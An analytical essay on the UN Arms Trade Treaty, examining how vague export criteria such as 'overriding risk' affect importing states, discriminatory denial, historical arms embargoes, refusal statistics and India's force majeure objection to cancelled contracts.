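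In the original case, with no such reports, the decision depends on how the office reads "overriding". To weigh risk against benefit, the office needs more numbers. If a violation would kill 200 civilians, a 30% chance of one means 60 expected deaths. If the insurgents have a 50% chance of storming the regional capital without the sale, which would kill 1,000 civilians, and the helicopters reduce this chance to 20%, the sale would prevent 0.3 × 1,000 = 300 expected deaths.

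| Reading of "overriding risk" | Applied to the helicopters | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Any risk | 30% is more than zero | Refuse |
| Substantial or clear risk | A three-in-ten chance of an attack on civilians is hard to call insubstantial | Probably refuse |
| More likely than not | 30% is less than 50% | License |
| Very likely | 30% is far too low | License |
| A risk that precautions cannot substantially reduce | Precautions cut the risk by a quarter, from 40% to 30% | Depends on whether a quarter is substantial |
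| A risk that outweighs the benefit to peace and security | 60 expected deaths against 300 prevented | License |

The same order, with the same evidence, is a compulsory refusal for some parties and a lawful sale for others.

Weighing risk against benefit leaves the exporting state the most room for judgement. Even if the office put the chance of a violation at 100%, the expected deaths would rise only to 200, fewer than the 300 prevented, so no level of risk would be overriding. (At 100%, the office would know that the crime was coming, and Article 6(3) would forbid the sale.) The result also depends heavily on the forecast of the war. If the helicopters reduced the chance of an assault only from 50% to 45%, they would prevent 50 expected deaths and cause 60, and the office should refuse the sale. The break-even point is a reduction of six percentage points, and no government can predict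 the course of a civil war that precisely. An exporting state that supports the buyer's government and one that dislikes it could therefore reach opposite answers, both with correct arithmetic.

A single agreed reading would remove only some of the exporter's discretion. If the threshold were "more likely than not", a licensing office that put the risk at 45% would grant the licence and one that put it at 55% would refuse. Evidence about how a foreign air force will behave can rarely settle which estimate is right. The importing state can supply information under Article 8, but it has an interest in the result. Definitions would therefore achieve less than the objectors' emphasis on vague wording suggests, because the exporting state would still make the estimate and no outside body would check it.

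### The opposite criticism: sales that exporters should have refused

Campaigners for the treaty also object to this looseness, but they worry that it lets an exporting state rationalise a sale. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic objects in particular to the use of mitigation for this purpose. Once a state has identified a clear or substantial risk of a serious human rights violation, the clinic finds it difficult to imagine measures that could effectively reduce it. In the helicopter case, it would presumably doubt that training and inspections lowered the risk by ten percentage points.

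The civil war in Sudan has given the critics a current example. At a meeting of the treaty's parties in March 2026, Control Arms argued that an exporting state's duties continue after it grants a licence, and that open-ended licences are inconsistent with Article 7(7). No delegation responded, according to the *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026) from the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation. In its notes for delegations to CSP12, the treaty's twelfth annual conference, Control Arms (2026) warned that failing to respond to documented violations could damage the treaty's credibility.

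A vague rule can allow both wrongful refusals and wrongful sales, so the importing states and the campaigners could both be right. But the importing states' criticism of Article 7 is weaker, because governments could turn away a buyer for any reason before the treaty existed, and for the most part they still can. The article requires exporting states to refuse some sales but never requires them to make one. The United States said on the day of the vote that the treaty sets a floor, not a ceiling, for national policies, and the preamble leaves states free to adopt stricter measures.

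No definition of "overriding risk" would therefore have guaranteed an importing state a delivery. If the parties agreed that the term means "more likely than not", the exporting state in the example would still be free to sell the helicopters or to refuse. A precise definition would mainly help the campaigners, since it would make some sales clearly unlawful. Court review would also mainly help them, at least in the form that delegations mentioned in 2026, which was review of licences already granted. Such a review can stop a sale, but it doesn't help a foreign government that has been turned down.

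The criteria may have changed how a refusal looks for importing states. An exporting government that once had to admit that it disliked the buyer can now say that it is complying with a treaty on war crimes and human rights, which also damages the buyer's reputation. This harm is real, but it is smaller than the harm from a new legal power to refuse would be, and exporting states already had that power. The only wording in Article 7 that might limit a refusal is the duty to assess in a non-discriminatory manner.

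### Egypt's benchmarks

To make the assessment less subjective, Egypt suggested tying it to benchmarks outside the exporting state, namely UN resolutions and the importing state's cooperation with the UN Human Rights Council.

The treaty already contains one benchmark of this kind in Article 6(1), which forbids a sale that would break a binding measure of the Security Council. The ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation notes that such measures include sanctions on individuals and entities that affect arms transfers, whether or not the Council called them an arms embargo. The exporting state has almost nothing to judge, but the Council's members still made a political judgement when they voted on the measure, and any of the five permanent members could have vetoed it to protect an ally.

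Other UN resolutions would have the same weakness. Governments vote on them, and condemn some countries while sparing others that have behaved as badly. If exporting states could refuse only those buyers that a resolution had condemned, a government with enough allies at the UN could avoid condemnation and buy what it liked. If resolutions were just one more piece of evidence, the exporting state would still decide how much weight to give them, and would keep nearly as much discretion as before.

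Cooperation with the Human Rights Council is a worse measure because it does not show how a government's forces behave. A government can admit every UN investigator who asks while its air force bombs villages, and a government with a disciplined army may keep investigators out because it considers their mandate biased. A good record of cooperation might lower the risk estimate for the helicopters a little, but it could not replace that estimate.

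The proposal would mostly move political judgement to another body, but that could still be an improvement for importing states. They would know the benchmark before placing an order, every exporting state would use the same one, and importers would have a vote, or at least a hearing, in the body that applied it. They have none of these advantages now. The proposal is also much more modest than the independent panel that would have examined exporters' decisions themselves.

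In February 2025, Control Arms raised a similar idea with the parties. It asked them to consider what role rulings of the International Court of Justice and findings of the Human Rights Council's special procedures should play under Articles 6 and 7. Special procedures are independent experts who report to the Council on particular countries or subjects. Their findings and the Court's rulings would have been better evidence than Egypt's benchmarks, because judges and experts examine facts, whereas resolutions record how governments voted.

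Delegations spent part of the discussion on whether a campaign group was entitled to propose a subject. On the substance, they restated the importance of complying with international law and of the relevant international mechanisms, "where applicable". The ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation's *Chair's Report to CSP11* (2025) records no agreement on how a licensing office should use the findings of those mechanisms.

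Egypt and Control Arms both wanted outside standards, but for opposite purposes. Egypt wanted refusals to depend less on the exporting state's opinion, while Control Arms wanted to make it harder for exporting states to approve bad sales. A binding benchmark would do both, so exporting states would lose freedom to refuse sales as well as to approve them. It would also make some importing states' records count against them with every seller at once. This may partly explain why so few governments took up the idea.

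### How far the treaty's conferences have narrowed the terms

The parties have worked on Articles 6 and 7 since 2018, when their working group on implementation set up a subgroup on them. In February 2020 it sent all parties a form asking how they interpret the key terms. Twenty replied, along with the European Union and three non-governmental organizations. SIPRI counted 110 parties in mid-2021, so the published interpretations come from fewer than one in five. Most of the states that replied said they apply the terms case by case.

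The group turned the replies and several years of discussion into the voluntary guide, which the parties endorsed at their conference in August 2024. The guide is useful to a ministry that is setting up a licensing system, but it expressly does not give a single interpretation of the two articles, set new standards or make definitive recommendations. It gives at least five meanings of "overriding", so an importing state cannot rely on it to predict an exporter's decision.

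The later reports are firmer on the order of the steps in a risk assessment. Control Arms had presented a flowchart for assessing the risk of gender-based violence, in which the exporting state first decided whether there was an overriding risk and then looked for ways to reduce it. The 2025 report pointed out that Article 7 requires the reverse order, and Control Arms and the working group corrected the chart. Under the correct order, a buyer can bring itself below the threshold by accepting conditions. In the helicopter case, the figure that counts is the 30% that remains after the precautions, not the original 40%.

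The corrected chart has six steps, and the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation recommended in July 2026 that the parties add it to the guide. It makes the exporting state's reasoning more orderly, but the importing state may not welcome that reasoning any more than before. In one step, the exporter determines whether the recipient is taking effective action against such violence. The accompanying notes suggest asking whether the recipient has suitable laws, punishes offenders adequately and has trained its soldiers and police. The more detailed method therefore has the exporter ask more questions about the recipient's internal affairs, and answering them still requires judgement.

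The European Union has gone furthest in making separate national decisions consistent. Member states license exports themselves, an EU official told the treaty's parties in March 2026, but they share eight binding criteria, a non-binding user's guide, regular meetings, consultations about refusals and a confidential database. This system reduces the chance that two members will treat the same order differently, without relying on an outside judge. Importing states outside the EU have no part in it and may see it as a group of sellers agreeing among themselves on whom to turn away.

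No comparable system exists for the treaty as a whole. In the same 2026 discussion, delegations stressed that there is no standardized approach and that each state's controls should reflect its own characteristics and capacity. Chile named information-sharing and analytical capacity as difficulties, which again raises the problem of uncertain facts. Some delegations asked for more transparency about how states reach their decisions, as several had the year before, and one proposal was to track whether states document their decision-making. Publishing reasons would let a buyer that was refused compare its case with others, though it would not bind the exporting state.

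The July 2026 report proposed that the discussion of Articles 6 and 7 continue, with particular attention to the risk of organized crime. Control Arms replied that the discussion should emphasize Article 6 and violations of the laws of war and human rights, given the number of civilians dying in armed conflicts. Neither proposed a definition of "overriding risk". In March, delegations had listed "the place of political considerations" in an export assessment as one of the difficulties. Egypt and Ecuador had complained about the same issue 13 years earlier.

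## Discriminatory denial: refusing a buyer for political reasons

Importing states worry most about political considerations when these lead to discriminatory denial, in which an exporting state refuses one buyer arms that it would sell to another in the same relevant circumstances. For example, an exporting government might refuse a buyer arms because it dislikes the buyer's alliances or UN votes, but cite human rights as the reason.

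An exporting state can treat two buyers differently without discriminating. Suppose two governments each order 12 attack helicopters from the same state. One government's air force bombed villages in each of its last three offensives, and the other's has no such record. If the exporting state supplies only the government with no such record, it has a reason that Article 7 requires it to consider. If both air forces have bombed villages and the exporting state supplies only its ally, it discriminates against the other buyer.

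It is difficult to decide which circumstances are relevant. An older rule on the arms trade largely avoids this problem by specifying which two buyers to compare. Under the fifth Hague Convention of 1907, a neutral state need not stop its firms from selling arms to countries at war, but if it restricts the sales, it must treat both sides alike. The Arms Trade Treaty does not specify which buyers to compare, so a buyer that complains of discrimination must first argue that some other buyer is in the same position.

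### What the treaty's non-discrimination clauses require

Article 5(1) requires each party to implement the treaty in a "consistent, objective and non-discriminatory manner", and Article 7(1) repeats the last two adjectives for the export assessment. The treaty does not define these terms. On an ordinary reading, an objective assessment rests on evidence about the arms and their likely use, and a non-discriminatory one applies the same threshold to every buyer. If a 30% chance of a serious violation rules out a sale to one air force, it must also rule out a sale to any other that offers the same benefits and accepts the same precautions.

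The treaty's non-discrimination clauses give a buyer limited protection, because they govern how a state applies the treaty, which never obliges it to export. A government could assess an order fairly, find the risk acceptable and still refuse because of a dispute over fishing rights. It is doubtful whether this would breach Article 5(1), since the refusal would not be an application of the treaty's rules. The clauses apply most clearly when an exporting state presents its refusal as the result of an Article 7 assessment.

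Equal treatment does not guarantee delivery either. An exporting state that has supplied helicopters to one air force and refused them to another with the same record can correct the inconsistency by refusing both. Campaigners would welcome that, but the second buyer would still not receive the helicopters.

A government can also legitimately consider politics when it assesses how the arms would affect peace and security. It may sincerely believe that arming its ally deters a war and that arming the ally's rival makes one more likely. The alliance is then relevant, and two air forces with the same record are no longer in the same position. GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, found in a 2019 study that parties assess an export's effect on peace and security in very different ways, while their criteria on violations of the laws of war and human rights are similar or nearly identical.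 According to *Taking Stock of the Arms Trade Treaty* (Varisco, Maletta and Robin, 2021), some parties count it in a buyer's favour that it will use the arms in peace operations or against terrorism.

### Why a refused buyer can hardly prove a breach

To prove discrimination, a buyer would need to know why the exporting state refused it and what that state sold to others, and the treaty helps with neither. The company that wants to sell usually applies for the licence, so the buyer's government is not a party to the procedure. Article 8 lets an importing party ask about "pending or actual export authorizations", but a refused application is no longer pending and never became an authorization. The treaty's record-keeping and reporting duties also cover only authorizations and actual exports.

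Some governments publish their refusals. *Arms Trade Treaty reporting on small arms transfers* (Costa and Holtom, 2026) reports that the Netherlands gives the destination, recipient, end user, goods and reasons. Others share this information only with fellow members of the European Union or the Wassenaar Arrangement. Costa and Holtom, writing for the UN's disarmament research institute, suggest that the treaty's parties could exchange refusals through their own information platform. An importing state could use published reasons to contest a refusal, but if only exporting states see the reasons, one government's refusal may lead others to refuse too.

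Information about sales to other buyers is also incomplete. Twenty-four of the parties' annual reports for 2024 are not public, compared with four for 2015. Seven of the states that do publish always combine some of their data on small arms, which can hide who bought what. Wilton Park's *Transparency and reporting, and use of information* (2026) adds that many reports arrive late or not at all.

Even with full information, the exporting state could usually point to some difference between the two buyers. British sales to Saudi Arabia, one of the 23 abstaining states, show how much can depend on how the exporter describes the evidence. *Controlling weapons circulation in a postcolonial militarised world* (2018) mentions the controversy over these sales during the war in Yemen among the discouraging signs since the treaty entered into force. In June 2019 the Court of Appeal in London ruled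 that the government had acted unlawfully by not assessing whether the Saudi-led coalition had broken the laws of war. The government then made the assessment, concluded in July 2020 that any violations were "isolated incidents", and resumed licensing. It could have refused another buyer with a similar record by saying that buyer's violations formed a pattern. The other buyer might suspect that friendship made the difference, but it could hardly prove this.

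Unequal treatment can also result from a lack of information rather than political bias. In a survey by Varisco and colleagues, one government said that states with few embassies abroad find it particularly hard to gather useful information on risks. Such a state may refuse a buyer it knows little about and supply an equally risky one whose assurances it can check.

A buyer with good evidence would still have few places to take it. Of the 23 abstaining states, 21 are not parties and cannot invoke the treaty. Parties can take a dispute to a court or to arbitration only if both sides agree. They do not use their conferences to raise such disputes either, because they regard individual transfers as a national prerogative and, as Varisco and colleagues found, do not exchange reasons for denying or allowing them. Parties are also reluctant to discuss complaints about sales. During a discussion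 of how well Articles 6 and 7 were working, a Palestinian delegate raised the use of transferred arms against civilians in Gaza. The chair told delegates to "stick to the agenda topics", according to the Stimson Center, an American think tank.

### Whether a state has a right to buy arms

The best reply to the objection is that the treaty took nothing from importing states, because no state ever had a right to be sold arms. Bromund (2022), in *War in Ukraine Shows Why Arms Trade Treaty Remains Bad Idea*, an opinion article against the treaty, argues that a nation does not need a treaty to have the right to control its own arms exports. Treaty supporters can use the same argument against the importing states.

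Importing states can invoke the right of self-defence against such refusals. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's "inherent right" to defend itself if an armed attack occurs, and the Arms Trade Treaty repeats this right among its principles. The right is of little use to a country without an arms industry if nobody will sell it weapons.

Article 51 of the UN Charter allows states to use force in self-defence that the Charter would otherwise forbid, but it does not entitle them to weapons from others. Similarly, a person who may lawfully use force against a burglar cannot require a shopkeeper to sell them a gun. If Article 51 did give states a claim to weapons, every arms producer would have a duty to supply any country under attack, and often both sides of a war, because both usually say that they are defending themselves.

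Bosnia made a weaker version of the argument at the International Court of Justice in 1993. The Security Council had imposed an arms embargo on the whole of Yugoslavia in 1991, and it still applied to Bosnia after Bosnia became independent and war broke out there. Bosnia asked the Court to declare that it must be able to obtain weapons to defend itself. The Court declined because the request was for urgent orders against Yugoslavia, while the declaration would have been a general statement of Bosnia's rights addressed to all governments. It therefore did not decide whether an embargo can violate the right of self-defence. Bosnia asked only for the freedom to buy from willing sellers, which an importing state still has when an exporter refuses to supply it.

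The Court's 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States helps importing states on a different point. The United States had complained about the size of Nicaragua's army. The Court held that international law limits how heavily a sovereign state may arm itself only through rules that the state has accepted. Other governments therefore cannot treat a large arsenal as an offence in itself, but the judgment does not require them to help build one.

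Other parts of the same judgment favour the exporting state. Nicaragua had also complained that the United States had stopped its economic aid, cut its sugar quota by 90% and, in May 1985, imposed a complete trade embargo. The Court did not regard these measures as unlawful intervention in Nicaragua's affairs. It said that a state may stop trading with another when it sees fit, unless a treaty or other specific legal obligation requires it to continue. If a government may lawfully stop all trade with a country for political reasons, it may presumably also stop selling it tanks.

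States can, however, bind themselves by treaty to keep trading. The two countries had a treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation from 1956, and the Court found that the embargo broke it. The Arms Trade Treaty contains no such commitment. Its principles call for respect for states' "legitimate interests" in acquiring arms for self-defence and peacekeeping, but also in producing and exporting them, and the parties need only bear the principles in mind. An interest is also weaker than a right, because a government can respect it and still decide that something else matters more.

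The reply is therefore legally sound. The treaty even benefits importing states by creating a new written duty on exporting states not to discriminate when they assess an export, although almost nobody can enforce it.

### Political refusals before and after the vote

Importing states had good reason to expect political refusals, whatever the law said. India is the clearest example. It tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998, and the United States ended military sales to it under a law that prescribed sanctions for such tests. Work with an American company on the flight controls of India's Light Combat Aircraft stopped, and the Indian navy struggled to keep its British-built Sea King helicopters flying because they contained American parts. India still had its nuclear weapons when President George W. Bush waived the sanctions on 22 September 2001, but the United States now wanted its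 cooperation after the attacks on New York and Washington eleven days earlier.

Whether the sanctions were discriminatory depends on which states are compared. The United States punished Pakistan under the same law when it tested two weeks after India. But the law did not apply to the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers, and France and China had tested as recently as 1996 without such a penalty. An American official would have said that India and Pakistan were alike and that France was different because the treaty recognized it as a nuclear power. India had rejected the treaty because of that distinction.

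The measures against Indonesia had a stronger humanitarian basis. Indonesia had invaded East Timor in 1975, and in November 1991 its soldiers shot demonstrators at a cemetery in Dili, the capital. The United States began to refuse licences for small arms and riot-control equipment in 1994. In September 1999, militias backed by the Indonesian army devastated the territory because it had voted for independence. In response, the United States suspended its remaining arms sales, the European Union imposed a four-month embargo, and the United Kingdom held back Hawk jets that Indonesia had ordered. Indonesia ran short of spare parts for its American aircraft and bought four Sukhoi fighters from Russia in 2003. The United States waived its last restrictions on arms sales in November 2005, citing its own security interests.

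An Article 7 assessment could easily have supported refusing rifles to Indonesia in 1999, since its army was involved in the violence in East Timor. The length of the American measures is harder to defend on this ground, because Indonesian troops had left the territory by the end of that year. The United States was also waiting for Indonesia to prosecute the officers responsible. Withholding arms for that purpose may be a good use of pressure, but it is different from preventing the misuse of a particular weapon.

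The measures against China have lasted longest. The United States and the European Community stopped selling arms to China after its army killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989, and both embargoes remain in force. France and Germany tried to have the European embargo lifted in 2004 and 2005, but gave up after strong American opposition and a new Chinese law that threatened force against Taiwan. China bought fighters from Russia instead and later built its own. Chinese officials have called the European embargo political discrimination. The 1989 killings alone no longer explain it, since several governments with worse recent human rights records buy European arms, and the 2005 dispute was mainly about the military balance in Asia.

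Egypt faced restrictions on arms supplies only after its vote on the treaty, so they cannot have influenced that vote. The army removed President Mohamed Morsi on 3 July 2013, three months after the vote, and in August the security forces killed hundreds of people while clearing protest camps in Cairo. European Union members agreed to suspend licences for equipment that could be used for internal repression. On 9 October the United States held back F-16 fighters, Apache attack helicopters, Harpoon anti-ship missiles and tank kits.

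The choice of weapons the United States withheld from Egypt suggests that its aim was political pressure, since anti-ship missiles are useless for clearing a protest camp. In April 2014 it agreed to release ten Apache helicopters first, for use against militants in Sinai, although they were among the withheld weapons that were easiest to use against people on the ground. It released the fighters, missiles and tank kits in March 2015. By then Egypt had ordered 24 Rafale fighters from France, a party to the Arms Trade Treaty.

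All these refusals were possible without the treaty, and the state that refused most often, the United States, has never been a party to it. In most of these cases the buyer also found another seller, which is still often possible. *UN Arms Trade Treaty's Difficult First Decade* (Alley 2022) reports that eight of the 25 largest exporters of 2020 were outside the treaty and accounted for 62% of recorded exports. But another seller is little help when an air force needs spare parts for aircraft it already has.

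### Whether the treaty makes a refusal cheaper

Importing states can object that the treaty makes it easier for exporters to refuse a buyer for political reasons. If an exporting government can say that international law left it no choice, the buyer has less reason to retaliate, and the government's own arms firms have less reason to complain.

Being able to blame the treaty for a refusal would change a government's decision only in borderline cases, and nobody knows how many there are. Suppose a government values refusing a particular sale at 100 units, keeping the business at 70 and avoiding the buyer's anger at 50. It sells, because 120 is more than 100. If blaming the treaty makes the buyer less angry, so that avoiding the anger is worth only 20, the total falls to 90 and the government refuses. A government that values the refusal at 60 would still sell, because the business alone is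 worth more than that, and one that values it at 150 would have refused anyway.

Blaming the treaty also has a drawback for the exporter. If a government says Article 7 forbids a sale to one air force, campaigners, opposition parties and sometimes courts may ask why it supplies another with the same record. If the government in the example expects this scrutiny to harm it by more than 10 units, the advantage of blaming the treaty disappears. The harm is greatest for states with many customers whose records are poor, which probably includes most large exporters. These states have some reason to keep a political refusal quiet, or to base it on national policy.

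The counter-reply therefore describes a real possibility, but showing that the treaty has increased the number of political refusals would require evidence from the years since it entered into force.

### Refused licences since 2014

The United Kingdom publishes its export licence refusals by reason. According to HM Government's *UK Strategic Export Controls 2025*, the UK refused 508 individual licences in 2025 (3.6% of the applications it decided) and 611 in 2024 (4.6%). The figures include civilian goods with possible military uses. One refusal can have several reasons, so the counts by reason add up to more than the totals.

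| British reason for refusal | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Nearest treaty provision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion to an undesirable user or use | 321 | 486 | 437 | Article 11 |
| Military use of goods that are not on a control list | 447 | 296 | 194 | None |
| National security of the UK and its allies | 175 | 180 | 113 | None |
| Arms embargoes | 39 | 53 | 74 | Article 6(1), for UN embargoes |
| Preservation of peace and security | 3 | 6 | 45 | Article 7(1)(a) |
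| Internal repression or serious violations of the laws of war | 22 | 39 | 35 | Article 7(1)(b) |
| The buyer country's international behaviour | 0 | 0 | 1 | None |

In 2025 the British government cited the security of the United Kingdom and its allies in 22% of its refusals, but repression and violations of the laws of war in only 7%. The security criterion openly distinguishes between friends and rivals, so the government evidently does not need to disguise such refusals as human rights decisions.

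China is the best example. Cooley's *UK Government Unveils 2024 Export Control Trends* (2025), a law firm's summary of the statistics, reports 600 refusals of the main type of licence in 2024, about twice the annual average of 304 between 2008 and 2023. Most were for exports to China, particularly because the United Kingdom had added it to the destinations subject to its military end-use controls. These controls name specific countries and cover goods that are on no control list and mostly fall outside the treaty. The United Kingdom singled out China even though China belongs to the treaty, and did not need the treaty to justify doing so.

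Refusal counts are also limited as evidence of discrimination. Suppose an exporting state refuses 4% of all applications, but two of the five for one buyer. If every application had the same 4% chance of refusal, a buyer with five applications would have two or more refused only about 1.5% of the time, but among 150 such buyers, about two would have that many refused by chance. A larger sample could rule out chance, but it would not show that the buyer's record was as good as the others'.

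The counts also omit sales that nobody applied for. The Council of the European Union's *Twenty-Seventh Annual Report* (2026) on arms exports warns that a low number of denials does not show how restrictive a policy is, because defence companies usually don't apply for a licence they expect a government to refuse. A buyer could therefore have no recorded refusals because no European firm applied to supply it. The EU also requires a member to consult when it is considering a transaction essentially identical to one that another member has refused. The second state can still approve the sale, but consultation makes the first state's judgement harder to ignore.

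### Refusals that cite the treaty

Public statistics do not show how many refusals cite the treaty. The British table has no row for it, although the British criterion on the laws of war is worded similarly to Article 7. A licensing officer who refuses a sale under that criterion also carries out the treaty, even without mentioning it. The treaty may therefore have influenced refusals that do not cite it. A citation would also be weak evidence of influence, since the government might have refused anyway.

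Several governments have restricted arms transfers to states at war in recent years. Andrea Edoardo Varisco leads the ATT Monitor, a research project that tracks compliance with the treaty. At the launch of the project's 2026 report, Varisco said that such decisions were in line with the treaty but "not always primarily or explicitly motivated" by it. Another speaker complained that most governments explain little about why they approve, deny or suspend transfers, according to the United Nations' *Launch of the 2026 Arms Trade Treaty Monitor report* (2026).

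In February 2024 the Court of Appeal in The Hague ordered the Netherlands to stop exporting F-35 fighter parts to Israel, relying on both the Arms Trade Treaty and EU rules. In October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court held that the decision belonged to the government and told it to reassess the licence, with exports suspended in the meantime. The abstaining states had feared that governments would use the treaty as an excuse to refuse buyers they disliked, but in this case campaigners used it to stop exports that the government wanted to continue.

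Venezuela's treatment in 2017 is closer to the political denial that abstaining states feared. The United States had banned arms sales to Venezuela in 2006 and had blocked a Spanish sale of 12 aircraft by refusing to license their American components. In September 2017, at the treaty's third annual conference, a group of states from the Americas called on all parties to stop transferring arms to Venezuela, which was not a party. The European Union imposed an arms embargo two months later, though Varisco and colleagues consider it unclear whether the conference influenced that decision. Security forces had killed dozens of protesters in Venezuela that year, so the call had grounds in Article 7 as well as in regional politics. But governments with comparable records did not face a similar appeal at that conference, and the case shows that states can use the treaty's meetings to organize pressure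 on one buyer.

### Whether joining the treaty changed exports

There appears to be no good statistical evidence on whether joining the treaty changed what states export. The GCSP study deliberately examined laws and policies instead of transfer decisions. Varisco and colleagues relied on documents, 22 interviews and a survey that 35 states answered. Stimson Center's *The Arms Trade Treaty at 10* reviews the treaty's conferences, finances, membership and national implementation. These studies can show that a country has adopted the treaty's criteria, but not that it sells to different buyers as a result.

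Some writers have drawn conclusions from individual cases. Bromund and Mosley (2023), in *How Progressives Enable China’s Exploitation of the Arms Trade Treaty*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, say that China kept exporting arms to repressive governments after joining the treaty in 2020, and that the treaty has hampered only Western democracies. Álvarez Martínez, a researcher at the University of Manchester, writes that states generally authorize exports despite concerns about human rights and the laws of war, unless doing so would cause them serious political damage. If that is right, the treaty has not caused many refusals, but those that do occur may well be political.

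A proper test would compare states' exports before and after they joined the treaty with those of similar states that stayed out. It would also have to account for the fact that states choose whether to join. Governments that already avoided abusive buyers had less to lose by joining, so they might have been just as cautious afterwards without the treaty. Large orders are also rare and take years to deliver, which leaves few observations for most pairs of countries.

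Such a study would also need to separate refusals made because of a buyer's abuses from those made for political reasons. Suppose that parties' sales to abusive governments fell by 20% on average. If sales fell equally for allies and rivals, the treaty would be working as its supporters intended. But the average could also be 20% if sales fell by 40% for rivals and not at all for allies, in which case the abstaining states would have been right that exporters use the treaty to refuse buyers for political reasons.

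## Cancelling signed contracts: India's force majeure objection

A refusal harms a buyer more after it has signed a contract, because by then it has usually paid part of the price and turned other sellers away. India's most specific complaint was about refusals at this stage. Its chief negotiator, Sujata Mehta, told the final conference on 28 March 2013 that India could not accept a treaty that exporting states could use to take "unilateral force majeure measures against importing states parties without consequences". She repeated the complaint in the General Assembly on 2 April. Both statements are in Mehta (2013), *India Opposes ATT, Abstains in Vote*. The Indian newspaper Deccan Herald reported that India had also raised the complaint when the conference opened.

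India had a lot of money at stake. IDSA's *India abstains and exposes the Arms Trade Treaty*, a comment from a defence think tank in New Delhi, described India as the world's largest arms importer and forecast that it would spend about $100 billion on foreign weapons over the following ten years. Indian officials also mentioned the Kargil war of 1999, which India fought against Pakistan while under American sanctions for its nuclear tests.

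### How a seller could avoid paying damages

Force majeure is a contract rule that excuses a party from performing, without penalty, because of an event outside its control, such as a war or a flood. In Indian government contracts it only suspends the duty to perform, but either side may seek to terminate the contract if the delay lasts more than 90 days, according to The Week's *Defence firms get major deadline extension under Force Majeure* (2026).

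India feared the following sequence:

1. An importing state signs a contract with a foreign arms company and pays an advance.
2. The exporting state refuses or withdraws the export licence and cites the treaty.
3. The company tells the buyer that its government's decision was outside its control, and claims force majeure.
4. If the claim succeeds, the company owes no damages for failing to deliver.

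Mehta's phrase "force majeure measures" does not distinguish the exporting state, which stops the sale, from the company, which claims force majeure as an excuse for not delivering. The state is often not a party to the contract, so it owes the buyer nothing under it whether or not the company's claim succeeds. The dispute is then over whether the company or the buyer bears the cost of the state's decision.

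A company can claim force majeure without the treaty, since a licence refused for reasons of national policy is also outside its control. The treaty might help a state-owned company, because a tribunal could suspect it of colluding with its government to avoid the contract, and that suspicion would be weaker if international law required the refusal. But the treaty could also weaken a claim. Force majeure clauses often exclude events that a party could have foreseen and provided for, and arms companies in states that have joined the treaty know their governments may have to refuse a licence.

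The treaty's effect also depends on when the exporting state acts. Companies often sign a contract before they have the licence, and Article 7 then applies in full, even if the buyer has already paid. Once the exporting state has granted the licence, Article 7(7) only encourages it to reassess, after consulting the importing state "if appropriate". It does not have to withdraw the licence even if the reassessment finds an overriding risk. A government that withdraws a licence therefore cannot truthfully say that Article 7 required it to. This matters less to the company, which has to obey its government either way.

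### What Article 26(2) protects

Article 26(2) is the treaty's only provision on the cancellation of existing deals. In the text that the UN General Assembly adopted, the treaty "shall not be cited as grounds for voiding defence cooperation agreements" between parties. Each part of the sentence limits the protection:

- A state may not cite the treaty, but it can still end an agreement and cite national policy instead.
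- The ban applies to voiding an agreement. A state that refuses a licence for one shipment leaves the agreement in force.
- The treaty does not define defence cooperation agreements. The term usually means agreements between governments, and the article does not mention contracts with companies.
- Both states must be parties. If India bought from France under such an agreement, Article 26(2) would not apply, because India has not joined.

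The July 2012 draft protected "contractual obligations under defence cooperation agreements concluded by States Parties" (Acheson, 2012, *Demanding more from an arms trade treaty*). The final text dropped the contractual obligations and changed "by" to "between", which excluded agreements with states outside the treaty. Indian sources told the newspaper The Hindu that India had agreed on wording with its main partners, but that the reference to contracts had disappeared from the final draft. After the vote, a comment piece in The Hindu blamed a group of key Western states, saying they had rejected India's proposal at the last minute.

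India was probably the main source of the remaining protection, although the same piece presumed that it was meant for agreements among NATO members or between the United States and Israel. *Article 26* (2021), a chapter in a legal commentary on the treaty, calls the provision "largely India-driven". In March 2012, India had asked that the treaty not affect existing agreements in any manner. It got an article on the subject, but without the reference to contracts that it needed.

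The campaigners' complaint was the opposite of India's. Acheson called the 2012 wording one of the draft's most egregious loopholes because it let exporters keep supplying a government under an old agreement even when they knew it would use the weapons for atrocities. Zambia pointed out that the wording contradicted another article of the draft, which let a state suspend or revoke a licence after finding an overriding risk. Switzerland argued that governments cannot normally contract out of international treaties. Oxfam's *Finishing the job* warned that states could classify all their arms deals as defence cooperation agreements, and the ICRC warned that they might make new agreements incompatible with the treaty.

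The final text mostly addresses these critics' objections. Article 26(1) protects other agreements only where they are consistent with the treaty, and Article 26(2) does not require a state to license a shipment. *Article 26* concludes that the whole article is likely to have minimal effect, despite the effort delegations spent on it.

The aims of India and the campaigners were more compatible than the dispute suggests. According to the comment piece in The Hindu, India wanted to stop suppliers from using the treaty to escape the penalties in their contracts. The treaty could have done this without forcing anyone to deliver weapons, by letting an exporting state stop a shipment while leaving the seller liable for damages. Campaigners would still have had a reason to object, since refusals would become more expensive and a government that had bombed its own villages might receive compensation.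 An exception for buyers that break their promises about how they will use the weapons would meet much of that objection, though the two sides would then argue over whether the buyer had broken them.

The chief American negotiator, Tom Countryman, told reporters that the treaty did not threaten India's security of supply. Deccan Herald reported him as saying that the treaty should make weapons harder to get for states that abuse human rights, threaten their neighbours or support terrorism, and that India was not one of them. His assurance reflected American opinion in 2013, but a large arms contract can run for ten years or more, and the sanctions of 1998 had shown how suddenly American policy could change.

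### What a valid claim costs the buyer

Suppose that an importing state orders 12 attack helicopters for $600 million and pays an advance of $180 million. Two years later the exporting state refuses the licence. The contract says that a seller that fails to deliver must return the advance with 5% simple interest a year, and pay damages of 10% of the price. (All the figures are invented.)

The buyer finds another seller, which charges $690 million for similar helicopters, $90 million more than the first. It has also spent $12 million on training that is useless for the new type and lost $18 million in interest on the advance. If it got nothing back, its loss would be 180 + 90 + 12 + 18 = $300 million.

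| Result of the force majeure claim | Seller pays the buyer | Buyer's remaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| The claim fails | 180 + 18 + 60 = $258 million | $42 million |
| The claim succeeds and the seller returns the whole advance | $180 million | $120 million |
| The claim succeeds and the seller keeps $100 million for work already done | $80 million | $220 million |

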